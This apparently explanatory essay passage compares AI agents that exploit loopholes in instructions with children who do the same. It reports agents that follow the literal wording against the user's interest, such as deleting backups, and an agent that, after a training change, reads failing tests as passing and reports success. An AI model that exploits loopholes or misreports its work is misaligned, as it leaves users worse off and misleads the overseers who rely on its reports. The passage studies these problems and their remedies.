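If the agent thought the engineer wanted one backup, she can prevent the mistake next time by writing "keep the last five". A clarifying question would also have prevented it, and better training in working out what people mean might have too.

These remedies do much less against a loophole. Closing one leaves others open. When one parent in the survey said "Stop jumping on that couch," the child moved to another couch. A clarifying question also helps little, because the listener already knows the answer. Ullman suggested to BOLD, a website about child development, that parents could add "…and no funny business!" to a request. The phrase adds no information about what the parent wants, so it can only work on a child who already knows what would count as funny business.

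For an agent, it makes more sense to deal with the conflict. The company could tell the agent that saving money never justifies deleting backups before an upgrade. If the habit comes from training, the developer could stop rewarding answers that follow the wording of every instruction but leave the user worse off.

It may also help to make refusing easier. People expect others to use loopholes when refusing has bad consequences, and the prompt in the ring experiment ruled out refusing by requiring the model to give objects on request. An agent that can report "Keeping all ten backups would exceed the storage budget" can leave the decision to the engineer instead of using a loophole. Choi and colleagues could test this by adding a sentence to the prompt that allows the model to decline or point out the conflict, and seeing whether it still hands over a single ring.

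A model that understands people better should misread them less, but it may also find loopholes more easily. Eight-year-olds are better than five-year-olds at understanding what their parents mean, and also at finding ways around it.

Treating the wrong cause can turn one problem into the other. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues reduced task badness by a larger amount, the agent began to read failing tests as passing. Such an agent might report success in good faith, and anyone who counted only deliberate cheating could mistake this for an improvement.
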